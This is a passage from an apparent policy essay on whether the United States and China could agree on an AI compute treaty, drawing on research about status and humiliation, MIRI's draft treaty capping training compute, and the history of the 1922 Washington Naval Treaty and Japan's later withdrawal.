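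A wider gap also gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but Gan's figures suggest that hardware restrictions add little time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, so protecting algorithms might help more than restricting chips. If a wider gap also increased the share of control the United States expected to win in a race, China would be more tempted to cheat, which could cancel out the benefit of the extra time.

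The main weakness in McGuire's argument is that a weak state can also wait and build. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It tested its own bomb three years later and accepted limits on strategic missiles only in 1972, when it had largely caught up. Enormous American superiority didn't make the Soviet Union sign in 1946, though one case can't establish a rule, and the Soviets had other reasons to reject inspections.

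China has similar reasons to wait, and its few orders for H200 chips suggest it is already building its own supply. More pressure would reduce China's compute now but give it more reason to develop its own chips. Weakness will lead a government to sign a deal only if it expects to stay weak without one, and controls that push China to build its own supply make it less likely to expect that.

Export controls can also make an agreement harder to carry out. Kokotajlo thinks they have probably reduced the chance of a deal, mainly because they encourage smuggling. If smugglers have scattered chips across China, the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Even if it wanted a deal, it might then be unable to prove to Washington that it wasn't hiding a secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

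Pressure would also affect what Washington wanted. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a government that is ahead can easily conclude that things are going well. Dulles reasoned much the same way about the Soviet Union in 1955. If McGuire's policy worked, China would ask for limits just when the United States needed them less.

Washington could promise to offer China a growing quota once the gap had widened. But China would have to believe that a stronger United States would keep that promise, which is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed. Beijing would find it easier to trust a smaller quota offered now, with increases on fixed dates, than a better offer that depended on future American goodwill.

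## Status and the refusal of second place

A smaller quota with guaranteed increases might protect China's interests and still be hard for its leaders to sign, because the treaty would rank China second in writing. Parity would be similarly hard for Washington to accept, because it would end the US claim to be first even if the US kept every chip it had.

Status is a state's rank as other states recognise it, so a country can become as strong as the leading powers years before they treat it as one of them. Security is the ability to survive and protect what one has, whatever others think. Prestige is admiration for particular achievements, and many states can have it at once. A Chinese lab that releases an excellent model brings China prestige without anyone having to decide whether China now ranks equally with the United States.

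Rank is harder to share than compute, because two countries can both have more compute next year but can't both overtake each other. Masterson (2020), in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, cites a reading of Hobbes in which people seek relative gains because they desire glory, a "positional good". In Powell's account, by contrast, a state worries about a rival's gains because the rival could use them against it. A state that wanted rank for its own sake would mind having less compute than its rival even if the rival could never use that advantage against it.

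Analysts already publish estimates of the American lead, and Beijing can dispute them, ignore them or call the gap temporary. It could not so easily dismiss a treaty ratio, because China's leaders would have agreed to it. A treaty that set the ratio at 5 to 3 in America's favor could therefore offend them more than a 10 to 1 lead they had never formally accepted, even though the treaty would leave China much better off.

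### What states do when others deny them rank

*Quest for Status* (2019), by Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, applies social psychology to China and Russia. A state unhappy with its rank can imitate the leading states in the hope of joining them, compete with them, or try to excel at something else. It is more likely to imitate them if it thinks they will admit it to their group. Under a compute treaty, a Chinese quota that rose to parity on a fixed date would keep admission possible, while a permanent 5 to 3 ratio would rule it out.

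Steven Ward is more pessimistic. In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), he argues that leaders who believe the existing order will never grant their country its proper rank come under pressure to reject the order itself, including rules that serve their interests. One of his cases is Japan's turn against naval limits in the 1930s. If he is right, a permanently lower compute quota could endanger other agreements as well as the AI treaty, because opponents in Beijing could cite the quota as proof that China had nothing to gain from agreements with Washington.

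Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) examines the gap between the status a state has and the status it thinks it deserves. Renshon estimates status from the pattern of embassies and other diplomatic missions that states send one another, and finds that states with less status than their capabilities would suggest are more likely to start conflicts. How China's leaders would see a limit of 60 units of compute to America's 100 depends largely on which capability they have in mind. The limit would be generous if they think of chips, since China has about 10 units, but it would look like a demotion if they think of the quality of China's models, which are only months behind.

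Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that humiliated states often assert themselves elsewhere, sometimes against weaker, uninvolved countries. France, for example, expanded in Africa after losing to Prussia in 1871. Barnhart also suggests that humiliation in the Cuban Missile Crisis may have contributed to the Soviet decision to seek nuclear parity. The Soviet example is evidence against expecting a large American lead to make China accept a lower limit on compute, though Moscow also had an obvious military reason to want more missiles.

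The same problem affects most of the historical evidence. Defeats and crises change what a state needs as well as how its leaders feel, and leaders may talk of humiliation to justify something they already wanted to do. Masterson criticizes earlier work for this and tries to avoid the problem by using experiments.

### Experiments on humiliation and its costs

In 2018 Masterson asked 804 Americans to write about a time they were humiliated, a time they felt ashamed, or their last trip to the grocery store. They all then read about a country that had invaded a smaller neighbour, and said whether they would support sending US troops. Some read that intervention would be very costly and others that it wouldn't be. Some also read that America's world status was at stake.

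Humiliation increased support for intervention, but only when intervention was very costly. The increase was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly enough to offset the 0.079 drop that high cost caused in the whole sample. Neither shame nor telling people that American status was at stake had a significant effect, and humiliation had about the same effect whether or not the text mentioned status. The results didn't support Masterson's expectation that humiliation would make people think more about losing status.

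In a second experiment, Masterson had 196 people play a two-player game for real money. Each player could attack or hold back, and if both held back, each received $6. In the high-cost version, a player who attacked a peaceful opponent received only $5, so attacking made no financial sense. In the low-cost version, the attacker received $7. Writing about a humiliation made people more likely to attack in the high-cost version, by a few percentage points at most, and made no detectable difference in the low-cost version.

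These people were recalling private embarrassments, and none had to rank their country. Masterson tried to repeat the work in China but could not, because questions about hypothetical international crises had become too politically sensitive there.

Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao ran an experiment with Chinese respondents, published in 2023. *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, summarises it. They randomly gave 1,890 urban internet users one of four texts. One came from school textbooks and presented the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising that began in 1899, as a heroic struggle. The others were a more balanced account of the rebellion, a report on China's Olympic volleyball victory and an article about interior design. Wu, who replicated the analysis, reports that 470 people read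 the textbook version and 467 read the interior design article.

The textbook version raised respondents' sense of national victimhood by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It also made them more likely to think that foreign governments wanted to slow China's rise, and increased their support for tougher policies, particularly on the trade dispute and US sanctions against Huawei. Export controls on AI chips are a similar kind of dispute, so this is the most relevant experiment on the subject.

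The effect on victimhood was 0.2 standard deviations among people without a college degree, and there was no significant effect among graduates. SCCEI notes that 41% of the sample had a college education, compared with 7% of the population, so the average effect on the Chinese public could be larger than the study found. But the officials who would negotiate a compute treaty are graduates. Just under 200 graduates read each text, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them. Respondents had also heard the official story since childhood, so a single page of text was unlikely to change their minds much.

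Feelings of humiliation can also spread between people. In *Catching Fire*, Masterson (2024) studied more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts and found that when users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do so too. The followers also posted more about using military force and holding on to disputed territory. An unpopular ratio could therefore become harder to defend than it was when announced.

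Masterson concludes in the published article that humiliation shrinks the bargaining range. The acceptance condition adapted earlier from Gan's model gives some idea of how large a loss of status would rule out a deal. Suppose that the two governments agree on race shares of 0.8 and 0.2, as before, but China's leaders also lose status by accepting a lower limit. In the low-risk case, no ratio would satisfy both sides if that loss were more than 0.32, or about a third of the value of survival. In the high-risk case, the loss would have to be more than 3.

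If humiliation only made leaders ignore costs, as in Masterson's experiments, it would do less damage. Chinese leaders who completely ignored the danger and expense of a race would insist on at least the 0.2 of control they expected to win. A deal could still give the United States between 0.75 and 0.80 of control in the low-risk case, and between 0.28 and 0.80 in the high-risk one. Wounded pride is therefore most likely to prevent a deal when the risk is low and neither government badly needs one.

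### The memory of the unequal treaties

China's best-known grievance about rank concerns treaties. After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing with Britain in 1842, agreeing to give up Hong Kong, pay an indemnity and open five ports to British trade. Later agreements limited the tariffs China could charge and exempted foreigners from Chinese law. Britain accepted no matching obligations, and other powers obtained similar terms. Chinese writers came to call these agreements the "unequal treaties" and to call the period from the Opium War to the Communist victory in 1949 the "century of humiliation".

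The memory is real, but governments have shaped it. Wang (2008) describes how the Communist Party rewrote school history textbooks from 1991. Under Mao, the textbooks had presented China's history as a victorious struggle for independence. The new ones put more weight on what the West had done to China. The rewriting began soon after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when the party had reason to look for a new source of legitimacy.

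Chinese officials still use the comparison when it suits them. When American and Chinese diplomats quarrelled in Anchorage in March 2021, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted a photograph of the meeting beside one of the 1901 signing of the Boxer Protocol, which had imposed a huge indemnity on China. The newspaper was implying that foreigners could no longer dictate terms to China.

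A negotiated compute ratio would differ from the Treaty of Nanjing in most respects. China would sign it without having lost a war, and the United States would also accept limits. But China's lower limit would be enough for critics to compare the two, and foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres might give them another reason.

In *View From Beijing* (2020), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment describes a long-standing suspicion in China that arms control is a concession "imposed by the strong and accepted by the weak". In an interview with The Diplomat, *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), he adds that China's strategists see arms control as a tool that the stronger side often uses to make the weaker one less secure. He attributes this view partly to inexperience, since few of them have studied how arms control might help China.

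The suspicion also appears in debates about AI. Writing about the governance of military AI for a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zhu and Su argued in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023) that the United States, Europe and other developed countries treat making "soft rules" as a way to build their own advantage. This complaint has little to do with the nineteenth century. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, from the same centre, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) called China and the United States "two AI great powers" that should work together. An agreement that treated China as an equal partner would presumably appeal to such writers.

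### Is it really about status?

A sceptic would point out that China's leaders invoke past humiliation when it is useful to them. Yinan He shows that from the 1950s to the 1970s, China avoided disputes with Japan over wartime history because it had more pressing strategic interests. Beijing began to attack Japan's view of the war only in the early 1980s, when doing so became useful at home. The Asan Forum's *China’s Political Trajectory and Foreign Relations under the Influence of National Identity* similarly finds that Chinese elites turned to anti-foreign nationalism when attacks on domestic enemies would not win enough support.

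The official story has also changed again. According to Chang, the party's account of the Second World War has become more self-assertive under Xi, and victimhood is no longer its main theme. A government that can revise its national memory twice in 30 years has some freedom to decide whether a treaty is humiliating. According to The Journal of Politics blog, President Jiang Zemin said he was too angry to speak when he learned in 1999 that NATO had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Six months later, China and the United States agreed terms for China to join the World Trade Organization.

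Security concerns can explain many of the same refusals. Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, found that Chinese strategists regard American proposals for nuclear arms control as a trap to lock in American superiority. Their reasons are mostly military: they fear that a first strike could destroy most of China's missiles, that American missile defences could then stop the rest, and that greater transparency would make China's forces easier to find. At the time, China had a little over 200 warheads and the United States about 3,800, so Chinese strategists would have objected to freezing that ratio even if they had no interest in status.

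What would change China's mind also helps to separate the two explanations. If the objection were mainly about rank, equal treatment and respectful language should do much to overcome it. But Zhao, like Hiim and Trøan, recommends more substantial American concessions on missile defence and other areas of US superiority. Zhao also thinks Beijing needs assurance that Washington accepts a relationship in which each could destroy the other. Parts of this sound like recognition of China's status, but they would also make China safer.

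Some evidence is harder to explain by security alone. Zhao has described a popular Chinese view that more nuclear weapons would earn the country respect, and warned that they might only inspire fear. In the 2026 Foreign Affairs article *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, he writes that Beijing wants to appear a responsible nuclear power and has been more open to proposals that cover all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A five-power agreement would limit the American arsenal little more than a two-power one could, but it would look less like submission to Washington. China would also gain from limits on Russia, however, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

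The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, says that China has a strong preference for international arms control on AI. If so, Beijing's general suspicion of arms control would be a poor guide to what it would do about AI. But China could want limits in general and still refuse a smaller quota.

Even a grievance that leaders invented or exaggerated can restrict them later. Yinan He finds that propaganda about Japan radicalised public opinion, and that factional politics then made it hard for the party's leaders to compromise. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to weaken a leader could use an unequal ratio in the same way, whether or not they felt humiliated by it. So the selective use of history weakens the case that rank motivates China's leaders, but it doesn't show that they could sign any agreement they wanted.

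Pride also gives Americans a reason to want to be first. In a 1965 draft memo, the Pentagon official John McNaughton weighted America's aims in Vietnam by percentage, giving 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat. Masterson quotes this as evidence that humiliation matters to great powers, but McNaughton added that he meant damage to America's reputation as a guarantor. Allies who doubted America's guarantees might have looked elsewhere for protection, so he may have been thinking about security too.

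*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey experiment on US trade policy. Respondents wanted to gain more than the other country when both were gaining, but this preference did not have the same effect when the other country was losing. A compute treaty that made both countries safer would benefit both, so if China gained more, US voters might resent that even though they were better off too. However, Masterson's American respondents were no more willing to send troops when they read that US status was at stake.

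American opponents of a deal usually give reasons other than status. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, favours talking but warns that agreements can constrain the parties that honour them and help those that don't. A government could hold this view without caring about rank. A lead in compute would also be useful to Washington for the military and economic reasons discussed earlier, even if no other country noticed it.

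On present evidence, security seems to explain what both governments refuse better than status does. Status mostly makes them more reluctant to accept terms that are permanent, public and visibly unequal. Negotiators can change a treaty's wording more easily than the balance of power, so formal equality is worth trying.

### The same ceiling for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, drafted a treaty along these lines in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of operations that anyone may use to train a new AI model, rather than setting a ratio. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal everywhere. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and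 monitoring, and below that they would need neither.

The ceiling is below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither company could train a model on that scale again, though both could keep using the ones they had. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 of them could complete the largest legal training run in about 12 days. China already has far more chips than that, so the American lead in chips would no longer let the United States train larger models than China could.

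The two countries would also have matching roles. Both would be founding members of the Executive Council that governed the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. A seat beside the United States could matter a lot to a government that wants recognition, though Washington might regard that seat as a concession.

The table shows how these identical rules would affect the existing gap.

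| Rule for both countries | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| No new training above 10^24 operations | Ends the American advantage in training larger models |
| Existing models stay in use | Preserves an American lead of some months |
| Existing chips stay in use | Lets the United States run about ten times as many copies of a model |
| No research into more capable AI | Prevents either side from gaining through better methods |
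| No advances in making AI chips | Could keep Chinese chipmakers behind |
| A founding seat on the council | Gives China formal equality with the United States |

MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American technological lead. That is true of the race to build better models, which is what most American officials mean by leadership, but less true of the use of AI. The draft requires owners to put any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, but it sets no equal limit on how many such facilities a country may have. The American advantage in running models would therefore survive and could grow as factories produced more chips.

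The ban on chip research is harder to interpret. *Article VIII* of the treaty text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". If this means going beyond the world's best chips, Huawei and its suppliers could continue to catch up. If it means going beyond what a country can already make, China would be held at its current level while TSMC kept producing much better chips, largely for American companies. Under either reading, the same wording applies to every country. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, describes the text as an illustration by people who aren't policymakers.

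Any competent negotiator would see that a shared ceiling on compute affects the two countries unequally. Chinese officials have long answered calls for nuclear limits by pointing to the difference in warhead numbers, and they would make the same comparison with chips. American officials would notice just as quickly that the ceiling takes away a larger part of what the country with more compute could otherwise do.

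Formal equality can help even if it doesn't deceive Chinese leaders. As with an equal halving, they could point to a rule that bound both countries. Critics could work out the ratio of chips but couldn't show that Beijing had agreed to it. This argument would probably work better in China, where the government controls most of the news, than in the United States, where opponents could quote MIRI's admission about the American lead.

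A uniform rule would help most if China's main objection was to appearing inferior. In the low-risk case above, it could save a deal by removing a status penalty of more than 0.32. It couldn't save a deal that Beijing rejected for fear of what ten times as many American AI agents could do, and it would strengthen Washington's objection if Americans valued being visibly ahead. The wording on chip research would test this early, since China would want an explicit right to catch up and the United States would have to decide whether to grant it.

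## Why Japan accepted smaller naval quotas and later rejected them

The 5 to 3 ratio in the earlier examples comes from a treaty signed in February 1922. Japan agreed to keep three tons of capital ships (the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated naval warfare) for every five that the United States or Britain kept. Its navy had demanded more, and many of its officers considered the ratio an insult. Japan still accepted it for more than a decade before demanding equality and leaving the treaty.

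The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of the closest precedents for an unequal compute quota. Its ratio was public, it covered the most important weapon of its day, and Japan agreed to it without having lost a war.

### Ten points that mattered to both navies

On 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the opening session of the Washington Conference by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships at once and scrap many of those they had. This would leave Japan with 60% as much tonnage as each of the other two. The final treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start a new capital ship for ten years.

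Japan's navy wanted a fleet 70% as large as America's. Its planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, and they assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender to win. Against 100 American ships, Japan would need at least 67. The American advantage would be only 43% if Japan had 70 ships, but 67% if it had 60.

American planners made a similar calculation. Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) describes how Japan obtained a confidential American war plan in 1920. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese naval staff concluded that the US Navy needed at least a three-to-two advantage before it could advance across the Pacific. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, also finds that the two navies' assessments largely agreed. The ten percentage points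 between 60% and 70% therefore determined which side expected to win, and no ratio could have satisfied the planners of both navies.

### Two admirals named Katō

Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, decided almost at once to accept the American plan. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), opposed the decision throughout the conference. Their dispute included most of the arguments that Japanese officers would repeat for the next 15 years.

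Tomosaburō had designed the programme he now gave up, a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. But in February 1919 he had already told a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States, and Japan then fell into a postwar recession. He believed that a country's armaments should match its industrial and commercial strength, and that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he also saw that a treaty would make the Americans shrink their fleet too, which would make it less of a threat.

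Racing could have given Japan a higher ratio than 60% if it had been able to pay for its whole building programme and the Americans had not responded by building more. On those assumptions, the British Admiralty projected that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships and Japan would have finished its programme of 16, a ratio of 67%. Tomosaburō thought his programme would never be completed, so he compared 60% with the ratio Japan could actually afford.

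Kanji agreed that the United States could outbuild Japan, but he concluded that a limit on peacetime fleets hurt the country with less industry. American factories could produce warships quickly once a war began, so the United States could manage with a small fleet in peacetime. Japan could not, because it would have to win early with the ships it already had. Kanji also argued that a sovereign nation had an inherent right to equality. In his view, accepting 70% would already be Japan's greatest concession, and 60% was a humiliation that the British and Americans were imposing together.

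Tomosaburō's argument holds if a treaty helps prevent war, and Kanji's holds if war comes anyway. The Pacific War proved Kanji right about American mobilisation, but he was probably wrong that a higher quota was the remedy. The United States outbuilt Japan by so much after 1941 that another ten percentage points in Japan's battleship quota would hardly have mattered.

### What Japan got in return

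Japan found the ratio easier to accept once Tomosaburō obtained limits on American and British bases. Japanese strategists doubted that a 60% ratio would let them win a battle in the Pacific, and the U.S. Naval Institute describes his demand for a freeze on fortifications as a way to make up the difference. He considered limiting bases in the Philippines and Guam more important than haggling over fleet size.

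Article XIX of the treaty barred new bases and fortifications, larger repair facilities and stronger coastal defences on most of the three powers' Pacific islands. It applied to the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians on the American side, and Hong Kong on the British side. It exempted Hawaii, and Singapore lay just outside the area it covered. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups, but not on its main islands.

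An American fleet on its way to Japan would thus have no strong base west of Hawaii. John Maurer, co-editor of Goldstein and Maurer, concludes that the arrangement gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Japan therefore gained much of what it had wanted a larger quota for.

Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship that Hughes had meant to scrap. It was among the most powerful warships afloat, and the Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for it. In exchange, the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, while both scrapped older ships. Japan thus accepted a slightly worse ratio to keep a ship it prized. Under the treaty's lists of retained ships, Japan had 60% of American tonnage at first, but only about 57% once the Americans had finished their two battleships.

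Unknown to the Japanese delegates, American codebreakers in an office nicknamed the Black Chamber were reading Tokyo's telegrams. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo instructed its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to try for 65% if they could not get 70%. As a last resort they could accept 60%, provided they secured limits on Pacific defences. Knowing this, Hughes could hold out for 60% with little fear that Japan would leave.

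The intercept probably mattered less than the story suggests. About ten days earlier, the American press had printed a statement by Tomosaburō asking for a ratio "slightly greater than 60 percent", which Hughes quoted in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. Newspaper readers could therefore tell that Japan might settle for less than 70%. The codebreakers helped Hughes get the best available terms, but they did not create the bargain, because Japan would also have preferred several slightly higher ratios to a race.

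It is harder to say how real the threat of a race was. President Harding told a journalist beforehand that the United States would race if the others refused, and Maurer thinks a refusal would have helped Harding win support at home for finishing the fleet. Bruce Berkowitz, a critic of arms control, argues that voters would have stopped the building anyway and that the treaty may have been irrelevant. Maurer rejects this because several American ships were well advanced and would soon have been hard to scrap.

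Thomas Buckley, another contributor to the book, thinks Hughes got a better ratio by not building warships than he would probably have got by building them. If Buckley is right, Tomosaburō overestimated what Japan would lose in a race and gave up equality for too little in return. But Tomosaburō had to judge American intentions in 1921, before three presidents in a row declined to build even up to the treaty's limits.

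The minister also controlled the decision. Prime Minister Hara Kei had appointed him because no civilian could have restrained the navy. That July, a naval committee had declared that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70%, and Tomosaburō ignored its report. When Kanji secretly wired his objections to Tokyo, he found that Tomosaburō had already won over the government and Admiral Tōgō, the hero of the war with Russia. On the day Japan accepted, a witness saw Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

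### Britain accepts parity, and France resents it

The treaty also required Britain, the foremost naval power for well over a century, to give up its lead. Before 1914 Britain had aimed for a fleet as strong as the next two combined, but at Washington it accepted equality with the United States in capital ships.

Britain would have found it very hard to keep its naval lead. It was projected to have 13 modern capital ships in 1928, compared with 24 for the United States and 16 for Japan. Britain also owed the United States a huge war debt, had high unemployment, and faced voters who wanted lower arms spending after the First World War. In 1920 the Admiralty had privately admitted that the most it could hope for was a fleet as large as any other single power's. Hughes's offer therefore gave Britain equality with the United States by agreement, which it would otherwise have had to pay for by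 building more ships.

British leaders conceded reluctantly. Prime Minister David Lloyd George said that he would pawn his shirt rather than let America dominate the seas, and Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, had planned to resign if Britain gave up its supremacy. The historian Corelli Barnett later called the conference one of the major catastrophes of English history, arguing that Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships. Britain instead let the alliance lapse, mainly to improve relations with the United States.

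Britain could tolerate parity partly because most of its leaders wanted the United States as a partner and thought war with it unlikely. They still insisted on keeping a 5 to 3 advantage over Japan. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, the smaller, faster ships that protected Britain's trade with its empire, and Britain meant to have far more of them than the United States. It refused to give up that advantage at the Geneva conference of 1927 and conceded full parity only in 1930, about eight years after the treaty.

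France took more offence, though it had much less at stake. At the opening session the organisers seated its delegates among those of the British dominions, and Hughes then left France out of the main negotiations for a month. It then learned that it would have the same quota as Italy. Joel Blatt, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, shows that the quota required France to give up almost nothing. Its navy had already decided to put off building battleships, and the navy minister said he would not spend "one centime" on the 175,000 tons. France accepted on condition that it could build as many cruisers and submarines as it liked, intending to use them to stay ahead of Italy.

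French nationalists nonetheless compared the conference to Trafalgar, and anger over it helped bring down the government in January 1922. Parliament ratified the treaty 18 months later, but declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests. Security concerns can't explain much of the outrage, so the French case is better evidence than the Japanese one that status matters independently of security. It also shows that the effect of status was limited, since France still signed and ratified the treaty and built the navy it had planned.

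### How the bargain came apart

In Japan the treaty hurt people who could organise against it. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous year's, and the navy dismissed many serving officers. Three of the young officers involved in assassinating the prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes these cuts had affected most.

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922. He wanted to put the naval staff firmly under the navy minister, and perhaps to let civilians hold that post, but he was dying of cancer. Katō Kanji became vice-chief of the naval staff and helped rewrite Japan's defence policy. The 1923 version named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and predicted that a clash would become inevitable. Tomosaburō reluctantly consented to it and died that August.

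Historians usually call his followers the Treaty Faction, and many of them held posts in the Navy Ministry. The Fleet Faction gathered around Kanji and drew on the naval staff and officers at sea. Tadashi Nakatani dates the dissenters' challenge to the treaty to 1930, but Asada's archival work shows that they had been preparing it for years. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) describes strong and growing opposition throughout a decade that seemed tranquil from outside.

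The Treaty Faction was still strong in 1928, so Japan's eventual withdrawal was not inevitable. That year, a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō reported that the Washington treaty was on the whole to Japan's advantage because it limited two much richer countries. But the committee also insisted on a 70% ratio for the types of ship the treaty had left out, so even moderate officers did not regard the treaty's 60% ratio as a precedent.

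| Talks | What Japan wanted | What it could get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | 70% of American capital ships | 60%, plus a freeze on Pacific bases | Japan signed |
| Geneva, 1927 | 70% in cruisers, destroyers and submarines | About 69%, in a draft compromise with Britain | Tokyo refused, and the talks failed |
| London, 1930 | 70% overall and in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines | 69.75% overall, 60% in heavy cruisers, and 52,700 tons of submarines | Japan signed after a bitter dispute |
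| London, 1934–36 | A common upper limit | No change in principle | Japan left |

At Geneva, Admiral Saitō Makoto's delegation worked out a compromise with the British that gave Japan a 65% ratio in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7% overall. Saitō's team recommended it, warning that failure would speed up a naval race. The vice-minister in Tokyo, Ōsumi Mineo, an ally of Kanji, rejected it because it was 1.3 points short of 70%, and told the delegates that Japan might ultimately have to fight to the death. The Americans disliked the compromise too. The conference collapsed because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers, which obscured how little room Tokyo had given its own negotiators to compromise.

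The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to these smaller ships. It limited Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, which carried eight-inch guns, but the United States promised to delay finishing three of its own so that Japan's actual ratio would stay above 70% until 1936. Japan got equality in submarines, though at a level a third below what it wanted. Reijirō Wakatsuki, a civilian and former prime minister who led the delegation, thought this gave Japan the substance of its demands.

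Most of the naval experts disagreed, including some who supported arms limits. Their chief adviser in London, Sakonji Seizō, said that Japan had gained the overall 70%, which mattered least, and lost on the ships its war plan needed. That plan relied on submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a Tokyo newspaper's account of Kanji making the same case to Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi. The United States would also be free to complete its cruisers just as the treaty expired.

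Hamaguchi overruled the naval staff with Emperor Hirohito's encouragement, and Japan signed in April 1930. Opponents then turned a dispute about cruisers into one about the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces. The naval staff claimed the right to advise the emperor on command without going through the cabinet. Kanji's supporters said that Hamaguchi had violated this right of command by fixing the size of the fleet against the staff's advice. The Navy Ministry held that fleet size was partly a budget matter, and so for the government to decide. Japan ratified the treaty, but in November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of his wounds the following year.

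The navy had told the emperor that it opposed keeping the London limits after 1936. Ōsumi became navy minister in 1933 and forced out the most capable supporters of the treaties, including Sakonji. The Washington treaty would continue past the end of 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

In the talks that followed, Japan demanded the same maximum tonnage for all three navies, the equivalent of a common cap on compute. An American admiral had explained at Geneva that, because of the distances involved, even a Japanese fleet half the size of America's would practically have equality in Japan's home waters. Equal tonnage would therefore give Japan a large advantage there, so Washington would refuse it. Britain, with an empire to defend in several oceans, had the same objection. Japan walked out in January 1936.

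### Money, security, status or faction

Money explains Japan's signatures well. Japan signed in 1922 after a recession and in 1930 under a government committed to cutting spending, and Saitō's delegates wanted to sign in 1927 after a banking crisis. But money can't explain the withdrawal, because the United States was still far richer in 1934. Japan may have found the threat of a race less frightening by then because the United States had declined to build the ships the treaty allowed it in the 1920s. A Japanese officer could reasonably doubt that it would race in the 1930s.

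Japan had also become less secure. New heavy cruisers could cross the Pacific without the bases that Article XIX had frozen, and the Japanese staff complained that these ships had almost turned the ocean into an American lake. The freeze that Tomosaburō had won as compensation for the lower ratio was losing its value, while the ratio stayed the same. Japan's aims had grown too. It seized Manchuria in 1931, and Maurer attributes the breakdown of naval limits largely to Japan's widening conflict with China and the Depression's effect on Japanese politics. Deterring American interference in a war of conquest required more ships than defending the home islands.

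Pride was plainly part of why Japan later rejected the quotas. In February 1930 Kanji wrote that the issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". Japan's demand for a common upper limit is the best evidence that he meant it, since the navy's calculations had treated 70% as enough for defence. Steven Ward, whose theory of status the previous section described, interprets the withdrawal this way. But a navy preparing for expansion would also have wanted more than 70%, and Japan had the same pride in 1922, when it signed.

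Factional politics best explains the timing. In 1922 one admiral had enough authority to overrule the navy. In 1930 overruling it took the prime minister, the emperor's support and months of conflict, and by 1934 Ōsumi had removed the people who might have tried again. Asada focuses on factions and how Japan made decisions, and denies that the planners' technical views came from anything peculiar to national psychology. But his sources are mostly naval, so he may understate the importance of Manchuria and the Depression. Without them, the Fleet Faction might have remained an angry minority.

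The most convincing explanation combines these. Lack of money and the freeze on bases made a 60% ratio acceptable to a minister who could impose it. His opponents then had a grievance that was easy to explain, and they prevailed once he had died, the freeze had lost some of its value, and Japan wanted more. A 70% ratio would have removed Kanji's best strategic argument, but probably not his ambition or his complaint about equality.

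### Which conditions would return in a compute deal

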